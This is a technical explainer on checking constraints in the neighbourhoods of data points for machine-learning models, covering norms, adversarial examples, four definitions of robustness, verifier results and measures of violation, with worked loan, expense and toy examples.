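# Local robustness of learned models: checking constraints in the neighbourhoods of data points

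## Why checking the data points is not enough

A machine-learning model is locally robust at an input if its output obeys a stated rule there and at every other input within a small distance. The idea developed around image classifiers, where the rule is that a slight change to a picture must not change the predicted class. It applies equally to models that approve loans or predict household expenses. Engineers usually test a model on recorded examples, which doesn't show how it behaves at inputs that differ slightly from those records. Researchers have found models that obey a rule at nearly all of their records but break it at inputs very close to them.

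### Models, labels and loss

A trained model is a function f that takes a vector of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each feature of the case, and returns an output f(x). For a loan applicant, the features might be income, the sum requested and a 1 or 0 for whether a credit history exists. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, they are the 784 brightness values. In classification the output is one of a fixed list of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse", and in regression it is a quantity, such as an amount of money. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score.

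The function contains adjustable numbers, its parameters w, and training sets their values. In supervised learning, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it, a model learns to predict explicit labels. A label is the answer attached to an example: the lender's recorded decision, or the digit that someone actually wrote. The loss L is a number that grows as the output departs from the label. For regression it is often the squared difference, and for classification commonly −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With N labelled examples in the training set, written (x⁽¹⁾, y⁽¹⁾) to (x⁽ᴺ⁾, y⁽ᴺ⁾), training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

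minimise over w: (1/N) · Σᵢ L(f(x⁽ⁱ⁾), y⁽ⁱ⁾)

Engineers keep some labelled examples, the test set, out of training and measure the model's prediction accuracy on them. The model was not fitted to these examples, so high accuracy on them is evidence that it will do well on new cases from the same source.

### A rule that holds at every record and fails beside one

A constraint is a condition that the engineer imposes on the output whenever the input meets some precondition. In an example from *SaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2021), the model must refuse a loan to anyone with an income under 5,000 dollars and no credit history. The model must obey the rule even though recorded decisions often don't. In the loan data used in *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023), 40 of the 492 recorded decisions broke the rule. An engineer may want the rule because past decisions were biased or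 careless, and a model that closely fits those decisions will then tend to break it.

Suppose, though, that the records are clean. In an invented example, four applicants without a credit history have incomes of 2,900, 4,100, 4,600 and 5,600 dollars. The lender refused the first three and approved the fourth. Training produces a model that approves such applicants when their income exceeds 4,800 dollars, which matches all four labels. The model also satisfies the constraint at all four records, since it refuses the three applicants the rule covers and the fourth earns too much for the rule to apply. Then someone with no credit history and an income of 4,900 dollars applies. The model approves the application, which the rule forbids, even though the constraint holds at the nearest record, only 300 dollars away.

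Any cut-off between 4,600 and 5,600 dollars reproduces the four decisions, but only a cut-off of 5,000 or more satisfies the rule. The training formula computes the loss only at the points x⁽ⁱ⁾, so the values of f between them don't affect it, and nothing steers the model towards the cut-offs that satisfy the rule. A loss that also favours confident scores would select a particular cut-off, but it would not take the 5,000 figure into account.

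A common remedy, regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss for each broken rule. The usual methods also compute this penalty at the training points, which limits how much it helps. In the example, a cut-off of 4,800 dollars incurs no penalty at any of the four records. Goyal and colleagues conclude that such a penalty encourages compliance on the training data but does not guarantee it elsewhere in the input space.

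A model's form limits how its output can vary between the data points. The graph of a linear model can tilt or shift but not bend, and most neural networks are continuous, so a small enough change in the input changes the scores only slightly. But "small enough" may be far smaller than any difference a lender would care about, and near a cut-off a tiny change in score can flip the decision. A test set doesn't solve this problem, because it only adds more isolated points whose neighbourhoods are also unchecked.

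On real data, the gap between satisfying a constraint at the data points and satisfying it around them can be very small or nearly total. In *DeepSaDe*, Goyal and colleagues trained neural networks with penalties for broken rules, then checked the region around each data point with a verifier, a program that can search a whole region for a counterexample. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and let each one move by up to 0.1. On the loan task, the networks satisfied the rule at 100% of the data points, but the verifier found a counterexample near 0.2% of them, or about one applicant per trained network. The spread between runs was larger than 0.2 percentage points, so the loan result alone is weak evidence of a gap.

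In the expense task, a network predicted five kinds of household spending under two rules: the total must not exceed income, and spending on going out must not exceed 5% of income. The network followed the rules at 93.5% of the data points, but 97% of the data points had a nearby input at which it broke a rule. Part of the reason is probably that income is an input, and lowering it by a tenth of its range while the predicted spending hardly changes is enough to break the first rule. These failures still matter because the model will be used for households with somewhat lower incomes.

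A model that satisfies a constraint at the data points can violate it nearby, but does not always do so. In the earlier *SaDe* experiments, which used linear models, the solver found no counterexample near any loan applicant at either of the two distances tried, even for models trained only with penalties. According to Goyal and colleagues, nobody knows under which conditions penalties produce models without such counterexamples, so the only way to find out whether a particular model has them is to check the neighbourhoods of its data points.

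Checking near the data makes sense even when the engineer wants the rule to hold everywhere. A solver searching the entire input space can return an applicant unlike anyone who has ever applied, and a violation there may never matter. A counterexample close to a record at least resembles a real applicant.

### Distance, norms and balls

To define which inputs are near a data point, we need a way to measure distance. A norm, written ‖·‖, is a function that gives the length of a vector, and the distance between two inputs x and x′ is the norm of their difference, ‖x − x′‖. Three norms are in common use, and they can give different distances for the same two inputs.

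The recorded applicant had an income of 4,600 dollars and asked for 30,000 dollars, while the newcomer has an income of 4,900 dollars and asks for 34,000. If we divide income by 10,000 dollars and the sum requested by 100,000 dollars, the two inputs become (0.46, 0.30) and (0.49, 0.34). They differ by 0.03 in the first coordinate and 0.04 in the second.

| Norm | Calculation | Distance | Within 0.05? |
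|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate change (ℓ∞, max norm) | max(0.03, 0.04) | 0.04 | yes |
| Euclidean (ℓ2) | √(0.03² + 0.04²) | 0.05 | yes, exactly on the edge |
| Sum of changes (ℓ1) | 0.03 + 0.04 | 0.07 | no |

The ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. With two features, Euclidean distance gives a disc, the largest absolute change in either feature gives a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the sum of the absolute changes gives a smaller square rotated by 45 degrees. For the same ε, the rotated square fits inside the disc and the disc fits inside the upright square, so an evaluator who uses the largest change examines the most inputs.

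A radius means little unless its norm is stated, because the three norms can give very different distances when there are many features. For example, changing each of 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a largest change of 0.1, a Euclidean distance of 2.8 and a sum of absolute changes of 78.4.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made by slightly altering an ordinary one so that the model gets it wrong. For a classifier, given a norm and a radius ε, x + δ is an adversarial example if x has the correct class c, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and the model assigns x + δ a class other than c. It is therefore a counterexample to one constraint, that the class must stay correct throughout the ball of radius ε around x. Constraints can also fail without an attacker, as with the applicant with 4,900 dollars, who was only applying for a loan.

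NIST traces early adversarial examples to work on spam filters in 2004 and theory from 1988. Two groups set off the modern research in 2013 when they independently found such inputs by numerical optimisation. One group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen wrong class, and they succeeded for every network and image they tried, usually with changes that a person could hardly see.

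"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a network for handwritten digits that made no errors on its training set and had a 1.54% error rate on its test set. Altering the training images by an average of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on them to zero. Larger random noise, 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors. Before this paper, people had widely assumed that a network would at least correctly classify inputs very close to its training examples.

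Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples, although many had suspected the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and move every pixel by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which is εmn if the weights have average absolute value m. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with n. Random changes mostly cancel out in the sum, which fits the harmless noise in the earlier experiment.

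Goodfellow and colleagues' simplest test used a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, a change that leaves the digits readable to people, the error rate rose to 99%. Because the model was linear, depth and complexity can't explain the failure. Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that standard supervised training does not require the function to resist such changes, as the four loan applicants illustrate. An engineer who wants resistance has to build it into the training procedure.

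Despite more than a decade of progress, NIST still lists the mitigation of adversarial examples as an open challenge and notes that stronger attacks later broke many published defences. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinary network for small colour photographs that classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0% under a set of strong attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255.

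### What an evaluator has to settle

Before checking a model around its data points, one must choose which rule to check. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) tested one network for pictures of clothing against three rules, all called robustness. For 100% of the images, a verifier proved that the network's scores stayed within a fixed distance of their original values throughout the image's neighbourhood. It proved that the class stayed correct for 34% of the images. The third rule, which limits how far the scores can move in proportion to how far the input moves, held for none.

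A ball around a data point is a suitable neighbourhood for images, because every vector of permitted brightness values is a picture of some kind. Language models also receive sentences as vectors, but Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that the ball around one sentence may contain no other valid sentence.

The choice of radius can affect the result as much as the choice of model. For the linear expense models in *SaDe*, the solver could construct a counterexample near 5.6% of the households at a radius of 0.01 and near 77.5% at a radius of 0.1.

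The share of neighbours that satisfy a constraint can depend on how those neighbours are chosen. Flinkow and colleagues trained a digit classifier to 99.30% accuracy and tested whether its outputs stayed within 0.05 of their original values when each pixel changed by up to 0.3. The constraint held for 85.64% of neighbours drawn at random, but for only 0.49% of those chosen by a search for violations.

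In *DeepSaDe*, one kind of network for sorting songs by genre was checked against the rule that a Beatles song must be classified as pop or rock. The network obeyed the rule at 99.97% of the songs, but 42% of the songs had a counterexample within a distance of 0.1. Both figures are correct, so an evaluator who publishes either has to say whether it describes the songs themselves or their neighbourhoods, and give the rule, the norm and the radius.

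## Stating a constraint over a neighbourhood

A constraint on the neighbourhood of a data point x usually has this form:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: if P(x′), then Q(f(x′))

Here P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition, a condition on the model's output. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow and colleagues allow the model f to appear in Q but not in P, so whether the rule applies to an input doesn't depend on the model. Many constraints have no precondition, and then Q must hold at every neighbour.

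For the loan rule, P(x′) is "no credit history and an income below 5,000 dollars", and Q(f(x′)) is "refuse". The four invented applicants from earlier have incomes of 2,900, 4,100, 4,600 and 5,600 dollars, and the model approves anyone above 4,800. Each income can vary by up to 300 dollars while everything else stays fixed. Around 2,900 and 4,100 dollars, the model refuses everybody, so the constraint holds. Around 4,600 dollars, the neighbourhood runs from 4,300 to 4,900, and the model breaks the rule at every income above 4,800. Around 5,600 dollars, the model approves everybody, but P is false from 5,300 to 5,900, so the constraint holds without ever applying. The constraint therefore holds in three of the four neighbourhoods.

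### Four meanings of robustness

Casadio and colleagues distinguish four constraints that researchers call robustness. The only precondition in each is that x′ lies in the ball. In the table, y is the correct class and f(x′)ᵧ is the model's output for that class.

| Name | Condition at every neighbour x′ | Number to choose besides ε |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the class with the highest output is y | none |
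| Strong classification robustness | f(x′)ᵧ > η | η |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ | δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ | L |

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, introduced strong classification robustness for a system that trains networks to obey logical formulas. Training needs a quantity that responds to small changes in the parameters, such as the output for one class, whereas the top class stays the same until it suddenly switches. Their version puts the threshold on the logarithm of the probability and covers only neighbours that are valid images, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

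The extra numbers make a constraint harder to interpret. Casadio and colleagues consider L the hardest to interpret, because it relates a distance between inputs to a distance between outputs. Few people could say what it means for two lists of class probabilities to differ by at most twice the distance between two pictures.

### Which definition implies which

Lipschitz robustness with constant L gives standard robustness with δ = εL, because no neighbour is further than ε from x:

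‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ ≤ L·ε

Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness. For example, with a single feature, let f(x′) = min(δ, 2L·|x′ − x|). The output never moves by more than δ from its value at x, so standard robustness holds at any radius. Close to x, however, the output moves by 2L times the change in the input, which is twice what Lipschitz robustness allows. A small neural network can compute this function exactly. A continuous model always satisfies standard robustness once ε is small enough, but a model whose output is too steep right at the data point violates Lipschitz robustness however small ε is.

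If the outputs are probabilities, strong classification robustness with η above 0.5 implies classification robustness, because no other class can match a correct class that has more than half the total probability. The converse fails here too, since probabilities of 0.4 for the correct class and 0.3 for each of two others put the correct class on top but below 0.5. With a lower threshold, the implication can also fail. If η is 0.35, a neighbour with 0.40 for the correct class and 0.45 for a wrong one satisfies the strong constraint, but the model misclassifies it.

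Standard robustness and classification robustness don't imply each other. Casadio and colleagues imagine a blurred digit that a network correctly classifies as a 7 with a probability of only 51%. If a slight change to the image raises this to 91%, the class stays the same but the output changes a lot. A change that lowers it to 49% barely affects the output but flips the class to 9. The two constraints agree more often on clear images. Standard robustness implies classification robustness when the model classifies x correctly and its top output exceeds every other output by more than 2δ, because the top output stays highest if no output moves by more than δ.

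The proviso about probabilities is needed because, on raw scores, which can take any value, neither the strong constraint nor ordinary classification robustness implies the other. With a threshold of 0.7, a correct-class score of 3 satisfies the strong constraint even if a wrong class scores 5, while a correct-class score of 0.4 fails it even if all the other scores are 0. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) applies the strong constraint to raw scores and wrongly calls ordinary classification robustness the stronger of the two.

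### What a verifier proved about eight small networks

Casadio and colleagues tested three of the definitions on two sets of greyscale images with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST, which shows clothing, and a reduced version of GTSRB, which shows German traffic signs. They trained four networks on each set, each with a single hidden layer of 30 units to keep verification feasible. One network learned from the labels alone. The other three also incurred a penalty whenever a search near a training image found a violation of one particular constraint. They then ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images from each set, with ε = 0.1 in the largest-change norm, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table gives the percentage of images for which each constraint held throughout the neighbourhood.

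| Penalty during training | Classification, clothing | Classification, signs | Standard, clothing | Standard, signs | Lipschitz, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard | 2.0 | 3.0 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Lipschitz | 34.0 | 4.5 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

Ordinary misclassification explains little of the failure. Larger networks trained in the same ways correctly classified between 86.6% and 93.3% of unaltered test images.

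Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger constraint helps a network satisfy a weaker one. The results for the Lipschitz penalty fit this, but they are partly due to the chosen constants. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness allows the outputs to change by at most 1, whereas the test of standard robustness allowed a change of 10. The networks with the Lipschitz penalty were therefore trained against a limit at least ten times as strict as the one used to test them. They still failed the Lipschitz constraint around every image, so the two constraints differ in practice as well as for the invented function above.

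The penalty for strong classification robustness barely improved classification robustness, with a gain of one image in 200 (0.5%) on each set. The missing proviso may be part of the reason. Marabou couldn't handle the function that turns scores into probabilities, so the researchers replaced it with one that cuts off scores below −100 and above 100. On that scale, one class can score above the threshold of 0.52 while another scores even higher.

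The traffic signs also show that standard robustness can be a poor guide to whether the predicted class stays the same. The network with the Lipschitz penalty satisfied standard robustness in the neighbourhoods of 97% of the signs, but classification robustness in only 4.5%. When each score may move by up to 10, the class is guaranteed to stay the same only if the top score leads the next by more than 20.

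### Domain constraints

Standard and Lipschitz robustness compare the outputs at two inputs. Many rules that come from knowledge of the subject involve the output at one input only. In *SaDe*, Goyal and colleagues write the two rules for household expenses as inequalities:

sum of predicted expenses(x′) ≤ income(x′)
predicted spending on going out(x′) ≤ 0.05 · income(x′)

The income on the right belongs to the neighbour, not to the recorded household, so the limit moves with the input.

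The formula is often stricter than the sentence that describes it. Goyal and colleagues describe their music rule as allowing only pop or rock for a Beatles song. Their model gives each of five genres its own score, and the formula requires a positive score for pop or rock and negative scores for classical, electronic and metal. A song with 2.0 for pop and 0.5 for classical is classified as pop, which fits the description, but it violates the formula because its classical score is positive.

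The same happens with a rule for Fashion-MNIST that is meant to stop a network from confusing clothing with footwear. In their 2026 paper, Flinkow and colleagues require the correct class of a clothing image to score higher than sandal, sneaker and ankle boot, and the correct class of a footwear image to score higher than the clothing classes. Suppose the network scores an image of a dress as 5 for coat, 3 for sneaker and 2 for dress. It has confused two kinds of clothing, which the rule is meant to allow, but the formula still fails because sneaker scores higher than dress.

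Classification robustness implies this rule, since a correct class that outscores every other class also outscores the footwear. An image for which the rule fails therefore lacks classification robustness too. For ordinarily trained networks and a radius of 0.1, the verifier proved that the correct class kept a raw score above 0.6 throughout the neighbourhoods of 41% of the test images on average. It proved the clothing and footwear rule for only 19% and left 1.8% undecided. So for roughly a fifth of the images, the strong constraint held but classification robustness did not.

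Other domain constraints compare several outputs for the same input. Fischer and colleagues required networks that classify small colour photographs to score "truck" higher than "dog" whenever the picture showed a car, and set similar rules for other classes. An ordinary network satisfied these rules at 93.67% of the data points. The researchers also extended the rules to the neighbourhoods of the data points and searched there for violations. For a second ordinary network, they found no violations around 50.47% of the points.

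### Label, own output, or neither

Classification robustness and the clothing rule refer to the correct label, so they penalise errors as well as instability. A model that classifies an image of a dress as a coat throughout the image's neighbourhood is stable but fails classification robustness. Casadio and colleagues object to training with such constraints, because the penalty for instability also pushes the model towards accuracy, and the engineer cannot weigh the two separately. They recommend comparing the model's output in the neighbourhood with its output at the data point wherever possible.

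For classes, that gives a fifth constraint, which requires the top class at x′ to equal the top class at x. A data point satisfies classification robustness exactly when it satisfies this constraint and the model classifies x correctly. An evaluator can therefore find the share of data points around which the model is stable but wrong by subtracting the share that satisfy classification robustness from the share that satisfy this constraint.

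Standard and Lipschitz robustness both limit how much the model's output can change between a data point and its neighbours, even when the change is an improvement. If the model misclassifies a data point but classifies a neighbour correctly, a large enough difference between the two outputs violates the constraint.

The loan and expense rules refer to neither the label nor the output at x, and penalise only forbidden outputs. Predicted expenses may be 10% of income for one household and 90% for an almost identical one without breaking the rule, and both predictions may be wrong. The same is true of a rule for photographs of dice, also from the 2026 paper by Flinkow and colleagues, in that it too penalises only forbidden outputs. The network predicts which faces are visible, and must predict exactly one from each pair of opposite faces. Predicting 1, 2 and 3 satisfies the rule even if the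 photograph shows 4, 5 and 6.

A constraint that refers to labels can be impossible to satisfy. If two data points with different labels are no more than 2ε apart, the input halfway between them lies in both neighbourhoods and would need two classes at once. Classification robustness therefore assumes that the data points are far enough from the true boundary between classes. Casadio and colleagues think this assumption is usually reasonable, but not for data sets with many ambiguous images.

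### Local and global constraints

All the constraints so far are local when an evaluator checks them around data points. A global constraint covers a region chosen without reference to any data point. The standard example is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its experimental neural networks take as input the distance to another aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. They score five pieces of advice, with a high score meaning bad advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

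One of the ten ACAS Xu rules, which Flinkow and colleagues write out in *A General Framework*, concerns a distant and much slower intruder. If the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, the aircraft's own speed at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's speed at most 60, then "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. The formula Q requires at least one of the other four scores to be higher. The precondition leaves the angles free to take any permitted value, so the region is a five-dimensional box.

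The global form is also necessary here for outsiders, who have no data points to draw neighbourhoods around because the training data aren't public. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues evaluated their verifier on the prototype ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times as large as any that earlier techniques could analyse.

Checking a global constraint gives one result for the whole region, while checking a local one gives a result for each data point, so an evaluator can report the percentage of points that pass. A constraint that holds globally also holds in every neighbourhood inside the region. A constraint that holds in every neighbourhood may still fail globally, because the neighbourhoods do not cover the whole region. Goyal and colleagues use both forms of the same rules. They state the rules for every input between the smallest and largest recorded values, then look for counterexamples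 near individual records.

Some constraints don't make sense globally. If the class had to stay the same within ε of every possible input, the model would have to put all inputs in one class, because any two inputs can be connected by a series of steps shorter than ε, and the class could not change at any step. Standard and Lipschitz robustness don't have this problem, since they allow the output to change gradually over many steps.

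Some rules combine a neighbourhood with a precondition. Flinkow and colleagues studied a controller that steers a gliding drone along a sloping line by shifting its centre of mass. The original rules compared the drone's height with its horizontal position, which a box with fixed limits can't express, so the researchers stated them relative to each data point. Under one rule, if the drone is just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output must be at most 0.187, which makes the drone pitch up. A controller trained in the ordinary way broke this rule at every randomly drawn neighbour.

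In *DL2*, Fischer and colleagues call a constraint "global" if it covers any inputs outside the training set, so even a constraint over the ball around a single data point counts as global. Their "local" constraints involve only training examples. One of their global constraints requires the Lipschitz inequality to hold between any input near one training example and any input near another.

### Constraints that hold for the wrong reason

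A model that returns the same output for every input satisfies standard and Lipschitz robustness for any δ and L. It would score higher on the Lipschitz constraint than all eight of Casadio and colleagues' networks. With ten equally frequent classes, it would also satisfy classification robustness around 10% of the data points, several times the share that their ordinary networks reached. Constant models can satisfy domain constraints too, such as a lender's model that refuses everyone or an expense model that predicts zero spending for every household. A satisfaction figure is therefore hard to judge without the model's prediction accuracy.

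A constraint can also hold because its precondition is false throughout the neighbourhood, as it was for the applicant with 5,600 dollars. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and it probably accounts for one of the published figures above. The clothing and footwear rule covers five kinds of clothing and three of footwear, but requires nothing for trousers and bags, which make up a fifth of Fashion-MNIST. For the ordinary networks, the verifier proved the rule in the neighbourhoods of 19.0% of the images it sampled, and this figure was the same in all five training runs. The simplest explanation is that these images were the trousers and bags, and that the rule held for almost none of the images it applied to.

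If so, the other results need the same correction. Training with the *DL2* method raised the figure to 31.0%, which would be about 15% of the images that the rule covers. The best method reached 97.4%, which would be about 97% of those images, so vacuous cases hardly affect that result. Evaluators can avoid this guesswork by reporting how many neighbourhoods contain at least one input that meets the precondition.

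A model can satisfy an implication vacuously if the "if" part depends on the model's output, because the model can learn to make that part false. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show this with handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from all the 6s in the training set and added the rule that if the network reads an image as a 9 after a half-turn, it must read the upright image as a 6. Existing methods tended to satisfy the rule by making the network stop reading rotated images as 9s, including rotated 6s, so the network did not learn from the rule what a 6 looks like. Li and colleagues' method, which tracks how each part of the rule is satisfied, reached 98.8% accuracy.

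Flinkow and colleagues keep the model out of P, so a model can't satisfy their general form by making the precondition false. But Q may itself contain an implication, and a model may be able to make that implication's condition false. In the car rule, Fischer and colleagues' formula tests whether the label is "car", which the model can't influence. If the formula tested whether the model predicts "car", a model could satisfy it by never predicting "car".

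*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) uses a softer condition that applies whenever the model gives "car" a probability of at least 0.1. If a rule contains one such implication for each of ten classes, at least one always applies, because ten probabilities that sum to 1 can't all be below 0.1. The model may still avoid the implications that are hardest for it to satisfy by giving those classes probabilities below 0.1.

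A constraint can also fail at the data point itself. Every ball contains its centre, so the constraint then fails in the neighbourhood at any radius. The share of neighbourhoods free of violations therefore can't exceed the share of data points that satisfy the constraint, and the share with classification robustness can't exceed prediction accuracy. Standard and Lipschitz robustness always hold at the data point, because there they compare the model's output with itself.

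Failures at a data point need different repairs from failures that occur only near it, but a single percentage combines the two. For about 90% of the households, the expense network described earlier satisfied its rules at the recorded input and violated them only nearby. Most of the recorded households in this data set violate the rules, so a model that satisfies them must make predictions that differ from the labels for those households.

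## Measures of violation around data points

After fixing the constraint, the norm and the radius, an evaluator must also choose what to measure. A neighbourhood may contain a violation that a search misses or that random neighbours almost never hit, and the violation may lie close to the data point or at the edge of the ball. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, separates questions about the worst case, such as whether a violation exists, from the question of how probable a violation is when the input changes at random. These questions have different measures, whose values can differ greatly for the same model.

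### A model with four data points

Suppose that a model adds its two features, f(x) = x₁ + x₂, and that its output must not exceed 1. The margin of a constraint is the amount by which it holds, and is negative where the constraint fails. Here the margin is 1 − f(x). With ε = 0.1 in the largest-change norm, each neighbourhood is a square with sides of 0.2 and an area of 0.04.

| Data point | Margin at the point | Smallest margin in the square | Violating share of the square | Distance to the nearest violation |
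|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0% | 0.3 |
| B (0.45, 0.45) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 12.5% | 0.05 |
| C (0.3, 0.65) | 0.05 | −0.15 | 28.1% | 0.025 |
| D (0.6, 0.6) | −0.2 | −0.4 | 100% | 0 |

Around B, the inputs with an output above 1 form a triangle in the upper right corner of the square. Its two short sides are 0.1 long, so its area is 0.005, an eighth of the square's area. C lies closer to the limit, so the short sides of its triangle are longer, at 0.15. Around D, the output exceeds 1 everywhere except at the lower left corner, where it is exactly 1, so the area of violation equals the area of the whole square.

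Only D breaks the constraint itself, so satisfaction at the data points is 75%.

### Whether a violation exists

Let h(x, x′) be 1 if the constraint holds at the neighbour x′ of the data point x, and 0 if it fails there. The data point appears in h because some constraints refer to its label or output, and h is also 1 wherever the precondition is false. For N data points, constraint satisfaction is

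CSat = (1/N) · Σᵢ min h(xᵢ, x′), with the minimum over all x′ within ε of xᵢ

The minimum is 1 only if every neighbour satisfies the constraint. In the example, this is true only of A, so CSat is 25%. Casadio and colleagues defined this measure and used a verifier to compute it, because a neighbourhood contains infinitely many inputs and testing cannot cover them all.

*SaDe*, by Goyal and colleagues, introduced the adversity index (AdI), the share of data points near which a solver can construct a counterexample. B, C and D have counterexamples nearby, so the index is 0.75. If the solver always reaches a decision, it finds either a proof or a counterexample for every data point, so AdI = 1 − CSat.

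Solvers often run out of time, however, and return "unknown". If u is the share of data points with that verdict, then

CSat + AdI + u = 1

Suppose the solver does not decide B. CSat is still 25%, but AdI falls to 0.5 and u is 25%. The true share of neighbourhoods without violations is then between CSat and CSat + u, or 25% to 50%. Calculating CSat as 1 − AdI would give 50%, which counts B as proved although it has a counterexample. Calculating AdI as 1 − CSat would instead count every undecided neighbourhood as containing a violation.

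Undecided cases can be numerous enough to obscure a comparison between methods. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) allowed the verifier 30 seconds for each case and reported the unknown verdicts separately. The 31.0% quoted earlier for DL2 on the clothing and footwear rule counts only proved neighbourhoods, and the verifier left another 36.6% undecided. For a rival method called STL, it proved 25.8% and left 35.0% undecided. The true shares therefore lie between 31.0% and 67.6% for DL2 and between 25.8% and 60.8% for STL, so these results don't show which method is better. Searching the undecided neighbourhoods for counterexamples could narrow both ranges, because each one found would turn an unknown verdict into a failure.

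### Whether a given search finds one

Constraint security replaces the minimum over all neighbours with a single neighbour z(xᵢ), the one that a search for violations returns:

CSec = (1/N) · Σᵢ h(xᵢ, z(xᵢ))

Suppose a search finds violations near C and D but misses the corner of B's square. A and B then pass, and CSec is 50%. A better search would also have found B's violation, giving a CSec of 25% for the same model. CSec therefore depends on both the model and the search, and is hard to interpret unless the search is named. Flinkow and colleagues ran two searches on their networks in 2026, one guided by each network's own training penalty and the other by the same formula for all networks. Using the same formula reduces the risk that a network looks secure only because its own penalty is a poor guide to violations.

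The formula checks only the neighbour that the search returns. A search that starts at a random neighbour and gets stuck could return one that satisfies the constraint, even for a data point like D, which itself breaks the constraint. An evaluator can prevent this by also checking the data point, and CSec then can't exceed satisfaction at the data points.

### How often a random neighbour fails

The local violation rate of a data point is the probability that a random neighbour breaks the constraint:

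v(x) = Pr[h(x, X′) = 0], with X′ drawn from a stated distribution around x

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposes measuring this probability because, once a counterexample exists, a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how robust the network is. In the example, B, C and D all fail CSat, but their violation rates under a uniform distribution are 12.5%, 28.1% and 100%.

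The rate depends on the distribution. Suppose each coordinate's change has a triangular density that peaks at zero and falls to zero at ±0.1. B's rate then drops from 12.5% to 4.2%, because its violations all lie in a corner where random neighbours now rarely fall. Webb and colleagues suggest that the distribution could also give more weight to more damaging violations. The result would no longer be a frequency that a user could expect to observe.

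Constraint accuracy, another of Casadio and colleagues' measures, averages over the data points. It uses n neighbours xᵢⱼ drawn uniformly from the ball around each one:

CAcc = (1/N) · Σᵢ (1/n) · Σⱼ h(xᵢ, xᵢⱼ)

Its expected value is 1 minus the average local violation rate. In the example, that is the average of 100%, 87.5%, 71.9% and 0%, or about 65%.

In *A General Framework*, Flinkow and colleagues draw only one neighbour per data point. The expected value stays the same, but with so few points a single run can be misleading. In the example, a single run gives 75% with probability 0.63, 50% with probability 0.34, and 25% otherwise. Averaging over a large test set removes most of this noise, but one draw per point still can't show which data points have high violation rates.

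A violation rate of exactly zero is almost equivalent to passing formal verification. Webb and colleagues treat the two as fully equivalent, but they count a tie as a violation, and ties can occur at isolated points. If the output in the example had to stay strictly below 1, the constraint would fail around the point (0.4, 0.4) at only one neighbour, the corner (0.5, 0.5). The corner has no area, so the violation rate would be zero even though a counterexample exists. This problem doesn't arise for a continuous model when the constraint allows ties, as the example's original constraint does, and the distribution covers the whole neighbourhood, because an output that exceeds 1 at one neighbour also exceeds 1 in a small region around it.

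### How far away the nearest violation is

The largest safe radius of a data point is its distance to the nearest violation:

ρ(x) = inf{‖x′ − x‖ : h(x, x′) = 0}

The infimum, inf, is the greatest lower bound of these distances. It is needed because there may be no nearest violation, as the distances may approach a limit without reaching it. In the example, raising both coordinates by r raises the output by 2r, so the largest safe radius is half the point's margin for each of A, B and C, and zero for D.

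This measure doesn't depend on ε, so the same set of distances can be used to check for violations at every radius. At ε = 0.03, for instance, only C and D have a violation in their neighbourhoods, and AdI is 0.5.

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, summarise the distances with two statistics:

adversarial frequency: φ(ε) = Pr[ρ(x) ≤ ε]
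adversarial severity: μ(ε) = E[ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ ε]

They define frequency and severity for classifiers that must keep the class they predict at the data point, and they take the probability over the data distribution. The corresponding share and average in a test set estimate these two quantities. For the four data points, the frequency is 0.75 and the severity is (0.05 + 0.025 + 0)/3 = 0.025.

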